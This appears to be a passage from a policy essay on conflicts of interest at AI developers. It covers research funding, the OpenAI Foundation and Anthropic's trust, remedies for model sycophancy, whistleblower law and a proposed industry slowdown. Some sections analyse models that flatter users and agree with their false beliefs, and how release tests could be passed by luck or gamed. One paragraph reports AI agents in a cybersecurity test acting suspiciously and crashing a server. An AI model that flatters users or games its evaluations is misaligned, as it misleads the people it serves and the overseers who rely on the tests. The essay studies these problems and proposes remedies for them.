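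Industry funding is common. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that 84% of computer science professors receive at least some. It also examined the sponsors of 25 leading conferences from 2019 to 2021. The ten that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind.

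Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, replied below the post that it offered no evidence of control. He said the conferences he knew covered their core costs from registration fees and spent sponsors' money on extras such as student travel grants, so they could survive without sponsors. This is a good answer to Lessig's test, because an institution does not depend on sponsors it can do without. The reply is weaker against Thompson's test, since sponsors who gave $50,000 or more to one conference got private meeting rooms and many other opportunities to meet researchers.

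*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems with models in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice.

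A company has an obvious reason not to study whether its product is addictive. But the universities' figure was only 6%, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation unless it shapes academic research almost as strongly. By the study's count, safety and reliability made up about 18% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 13% of the universities'. The companies did not neglect safety in general, but they may still have published little on the harms most closely tied to their sales.

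Strauss and colleagues offer another explanation, which doesn't assume that anyone is avoiding an awkward subject. Only the developers have full records of how people use their models and what goes wrong. University researchers studying chatbot dependence with public money still need a developer's permission to see the conversations. The study therefore recommends giving outside researchers structured access to data from models in use, probably with legal protection for companies that share it.

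## Changing funding, company control and training rules

An outside evaluator can report that a developer released a model too early, but the report won't reduce the developer's need for money. Thompson's theory treats that need as legitimate, so a reform has to provide another way to meet it. In Seattle's local elections, the city sends residents $100 in vouchers to give to candidates. Candidates still have to raise money, but they can now raise it from people who couldn't otherwise afford to donate.

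### Paying for AI differently

A government could not easily do the same for AI developers. Covering OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at its third-quarter rate would cost about $44 billion a year, several times the budget of the US National Science Foundation, and its rivals would want the same help. A government could more plausibly fund part of the work.

One option is for the government to grant computing time that only safety researchers can use. If OpenAI's superalignment team had held such a grant, managers could not have given that computing time to product teams. But a company can offset the grant by cutting its own safety spending. If it had planned to spend $100 million on computing for safety research and receives $60 million worth from the government, it can spend only $40 million of its own money and put the other $60 million into products. The government could forbid such cuts,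 but it would need to see the company's accounts to enforce the rule.

Another option is advance purchase, in which a buyer promises to pay for something that doesn't exist yet if it meets a set standard. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion on these terms for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A health service could promise to buy a medical chatbot that reliably corrects patients' mistaken beliefs, which would give a developer a large customer that wants honesty. But the health service would have to define honesty precisely enough to test it, and the developer would train its model to pass that test. The developer could also sell the health service an honest version and everyone else a flattering one.

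Either option would make developers depend on the government, which has interests of its own, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. An official who can cancel a grant at will has the same power over a developer as a large investor does. Vouchers avoid this because a formula distributes the money.

Limits on advertising would remove a source of revenue, and OpenAI would then have to restrict free use, charge more users or raise more money from investors. A ban on ads alone would also be easy to evade. A developer could take a commission whenever a user bought something its chatbot recommended, which would give it a more direct reason to distort the answer than an ad below the answer does.

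Having more funders would help protect an AI company from pressure by a single powerful investor, which OpenAI has faced. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, report that the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company with an uncapped one. They think this was at least part of the reason for OpenAI's restructuring. Lessig would call this influence strategic, because SoftBank used its money to change how the company worked. Thousands of small shareholders could not easily make such a demand, but they would probably have liked the same result, so spreading ownership does little to counter goals that all the funders share.

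The evidence for these ideas comes from other fields, mainly the studies of bond ratings and of Gujarat's auditors. Nobody has yet changed how an AI developer is funded and measured the effect on its models.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI and Anthropic take investors' money, but each gives some power over the company to people whose job is to protect its mission. Fried and Reiter call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors.

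At OpenAI, the guardians are the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation owned 26% of the company after the October 2025 restructuring, but only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

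OpenAI accepted further conditions in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The company's actions in this area need approval from the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general secured similar commitments, according to Delaware News (2025).

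Investors cannot abolish this arrangement, but the Foundation can give up its controlling shares if its board agrees. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or in its own right to appoint directors. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if it made a public offering difficult.

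Altman's removal in November 2023 shows that the right to appoint and dismiss people can give a board little control in practice. Microsoft offered to set up a research team under him, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to remove him, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive. When the board agreed to reinstate Altman, all but one of the directors agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

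Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little because the company needs money. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and their own cause. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and a fall in its share price, Unilever gave the licensee the right to keep selling there permanently. At OpenAI, directors who apparently doubted Altman's commitment to safety removed him, but he returned, most of them left the board, and several safety-minded researchers later left the company.

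This warning is based on two cases. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, and he and Reiter acknowledge that OpenAI's directors may have had reasons other than safety. The same events support the opposite conclusion, that the directors had too little power, because Microsoft could offer the staff jobs. The 2025 agreement doesn't change that, since attorneys general can't prevent engineers from leaving.

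The Foundation's more recent record is better. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, called this encouraging but noted that the dates and reasons aren't public.

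The campaign was more worried about the attack on Hugging Face in July. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and testing resumed three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Its members work part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that they had their own staff to oversee the company.

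The Foundation, the committee's parent, also gains when the company grows. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation would use the money for charity, so committee members need not profit personally. But Thompson's theory is about this kind of institutional gain, which can make a decent person reluctant to slow the company down.

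Nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's. Kolter serves only the Foundation, and the agreement requires a second such director within a year of the restructuring. In September 2026 the Foundation still had not named one, though it had added two directors to both boards. Each of these directors runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

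Anthropic's trust appoints and can remove most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust receives advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trust lost its voting majority on Anthropic's board because a seat was left vacant, without anyone amending a rule. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left the trust's three directors and three others, including Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could break most ties.

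The trust also has what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Its designers called this "a kind of failsafe", according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay. Fried expects trustees to back down before investors use the kill switch, which would prevent an episode like Altman's removal. Backing down would also make the trust less useful, since the decisions that investors most dislike may be the ones the trust is needed for.

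Now that Anthropic is public, outside investors can no longer dissolve the trust unless all seven founders agree, so any one founder can prevent it. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
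| Who chooses its members | The existing directors | The existing trustees |
| Company directors it appoints | All | A majority |
| Outsiders' power over directors | Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in a year | Founders hold 50.1% of the votes for directors the trust doesn't appoint |
| How it could lose control | It gives up its special shares or agrees to new terms | The founders and a majority of voting shareholders dissolve it |
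| Power over releases | Its safety committee can halt them | It acts mainly through the directors it appoints |

The trust has not faced a test like the employ​ees' revolt against OpenAI's board. Foundations also control successful companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, but Fried and Reiter argue that those foundations' missions rarely conflict with profit, so their success is weak evidence about AI developers.

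### Keeping engagement out of training and release decisions

A developer could also change how it trains its models, whoever owns the company. It could keep hearts, thumbs-up ratings and return rates out of its reward signals. It could also show the people who approve releases only the A/B results on crashes, speed or factual errors. They would then not know which model was more popular, so they could not choose a flattering one for that reason.

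This would deprive the company of cheap information about whether the model is useful, since some users come back because they find it useful. The company would have to pay people to judge usefulness instead. Those raters might be less likely to reward flattery, if Shapira and colleagues are right that people are more likely to reward agreement when they judge answers to their own questions.

A company could evade the rule by choosing hearts because they track retention, or by picking training examples for their predicted engagement, as teams at Meta did. It could then truthfully tell an auditor that its reward included no measure of retention.

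### Sycophancy tests that can block a release

OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour problems will work only as well as its tests detect those problems. Suppose a rule blocks any model that endorses a false belief in more than 5% of 1,000 test questions. A model whose true rate is 6% has about a one in ten chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten such models on separate sets of questions, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. If the developer then retests a model that passed, using new questions, its chance of passing again is about one in ten.

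The test should also include users who are right, because otherwise a developer could pass by making its model contradict everyone. Blocking a release can also mean giving up other improvements, which is why OpenAI kept an earlier sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Someone other than the product managers needs the power to enforce the result. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could do this, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether "safety and security" includes sycophancy.

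### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward itself, to stop training from amplifying a preference for agreement. When a user states a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the score of every answer that agrees with it. The smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from rising on a given prompt is

λ* = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}.

As before, β measures how strongly training favours high scores. m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers, where r is an answer's reward, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If m₀ is already larger than m₁, the penalty is zero. The researchers proved that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of keeping sycophancy from rising.

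In the earlier invented example, a model agreed with a false belief 40% of the time. With half the weight on user feedback, agreement scored 0.1 higher than correction, and training at β = 5 raised agreement to 52%. If all the agreeing answers have one score and all the corrections another, λ* is 0.1, so the penalty cancels the difference and agreement stays at 40%. With a weight of 0.2 on user feedback, corrections score higher, so there is no penalty and agreement still falls to 25%.

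The penalty does not reduce the 40% that was there at the start. It would have removed little of the sycophancy in the models that Yang and colleagues tested, because most of it came before preference training. A developer could choose a larger penalty, and in this example one of about 0.46 would bring agreement down to 10%. But a larger penalty changes the model more and could make it worse in other ways.

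The penalty also requires software that can detect when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. This is feasible for a question about history but much harder for a complaint about a husband. If the software wrongly marks a user as mistaken, it will penalize the model for agreeing with someone who is right. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing, so developers would probably use one for all prompts. This would control the average level of agreement, but agreement could still rise on some subjects and fall on others.

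Training might also teach the model to flatter in ways the software misses, such as mentioning only the facts that support the user's view. A developer could also weaken the penalty by defining false beliefs narrowly.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their formula on a model. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when they used the adjusted reward to pick the best of several answers. This supports the general idea of penalizing agreement, but it doesn't show that the minimal penalty preserves a model's other abilities better than a cruder one.

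### Protecting people who report lawful harm

Outsiders may never learn that a company has bent its training rules unless an employee tells them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, quote its central complaint: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Institutional corruption is lawful by definition, so these protections don't cover most of it.

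The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement never to disparage OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million in shares. Lessig offered to represent him for free and soon had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that vested options count as wages under California law, so a company can't withhold them to make someone sign, and that he was considering lawsuits and legislation. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company promised not to enforce the terms. Press coverage had secured this promise without a new law, but other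 companies could still legally write similar agreements.

California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report dangers that no other law forbids. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The statute also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, for example by not following its published safety framework. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

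A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has a lower threshold. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

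An engineer might know that managers overruled their reviewers and kept a flattering model because it retained more users. SB 53 would probably not protect her, since flattery is unlikely to meet its definition of a catastrophe. The federal bill might, if she had evidence that the model was worsening users' delusions. It would not protect her if she could show only that managers regularly overruled reviewers to meet growth targets, which is what Thompson would most want to know. She could report to the government or inside the company, but Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect her if she went to the press. Those limits help companies keep their trade secrets.

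Sayidali and colleagues identify three other gaps in the bill. It would make secrecy agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers, but companies could still use them to frighten people who don't know that. It would not cover unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off. It also leaves unclear whether taking back someone's shares counts as retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission addressed the first problem in finance by making it an offence to impose such an agreement. It has also awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Its record shows that insiders will come forward when a regulator pays for tips, but not how many would do so for protection alone.

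### Slowing down together

Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help the public much, because rivals would quickly take any business those companies declined. Anthropic cited the same competitive pressure when it withdrew its promise to pause, and many people in the industry want a joint solution. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the call.

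On 18 September, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development was itself an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The complaint has some logic, because rivals who agree to hold back better products harm customers much as they would by agreeing to raise prices. But the subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed to act, since their leaders could share an opinion without making an agreement. US courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law.

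Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A law that bound every developer would make a private agreement unnecessary. In November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, along with the 60-to-90-day wait. Under such a law, a careful developer would know that its rivals had to wait too.

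David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Large developers can afford assessments more easily than new ones can, and the public would wait longer for useful models as well as dangerous ones. A company could also try to evade the waiting period by dividing one big advance into several small ones, or by training in a country without the rule. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait will provide little evidence about the proposed one, because it is much shorter and applies to only one company.

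### Which remedies have the best evidence

The training rules have the most direct support because researchers have changed the rewards of real models and measured the results. Evidence for changing who controls a company comes from a few cases, and nobody has tried the joint proposals.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removing users' reactions from rewards | Meta's randomised live test, in which more weight on hearts made answers less helpful | Much sycophancy has other sources |
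| 2 | Agreement penalty | A mathematical proof and an experiment with a similar penalty | Nobody has tested the minimal version |
| 3 | Sycophancy tests that can block a release | OpenAI's failure without one, and its safety committee's use of its power to delay models | No comparison of releases with and without such a test |
| 4 | Control by a foundation or trust | Three companies, two of which had public breakdowns | Too few cases to separate the design from the people |
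| 5 | Whistleblower protection | Tips to financial regulators | Rests mainly on analogy |
| 6 | Different funding | Credit ratings and Gujarat's audits | Rests only on analogy |
| 7 | Joint slowdown | Game theory | No trial, and no close precedent |

Ranking the remedies by how directly they reduce a developer's dependence on investors and customers would nearly reverse the order. A company can remove hearts from its training reward in an afternoon and put them back before its next funding round. Training rules are therefore likely to last only if someone who doesn't need that funding can enforce them.
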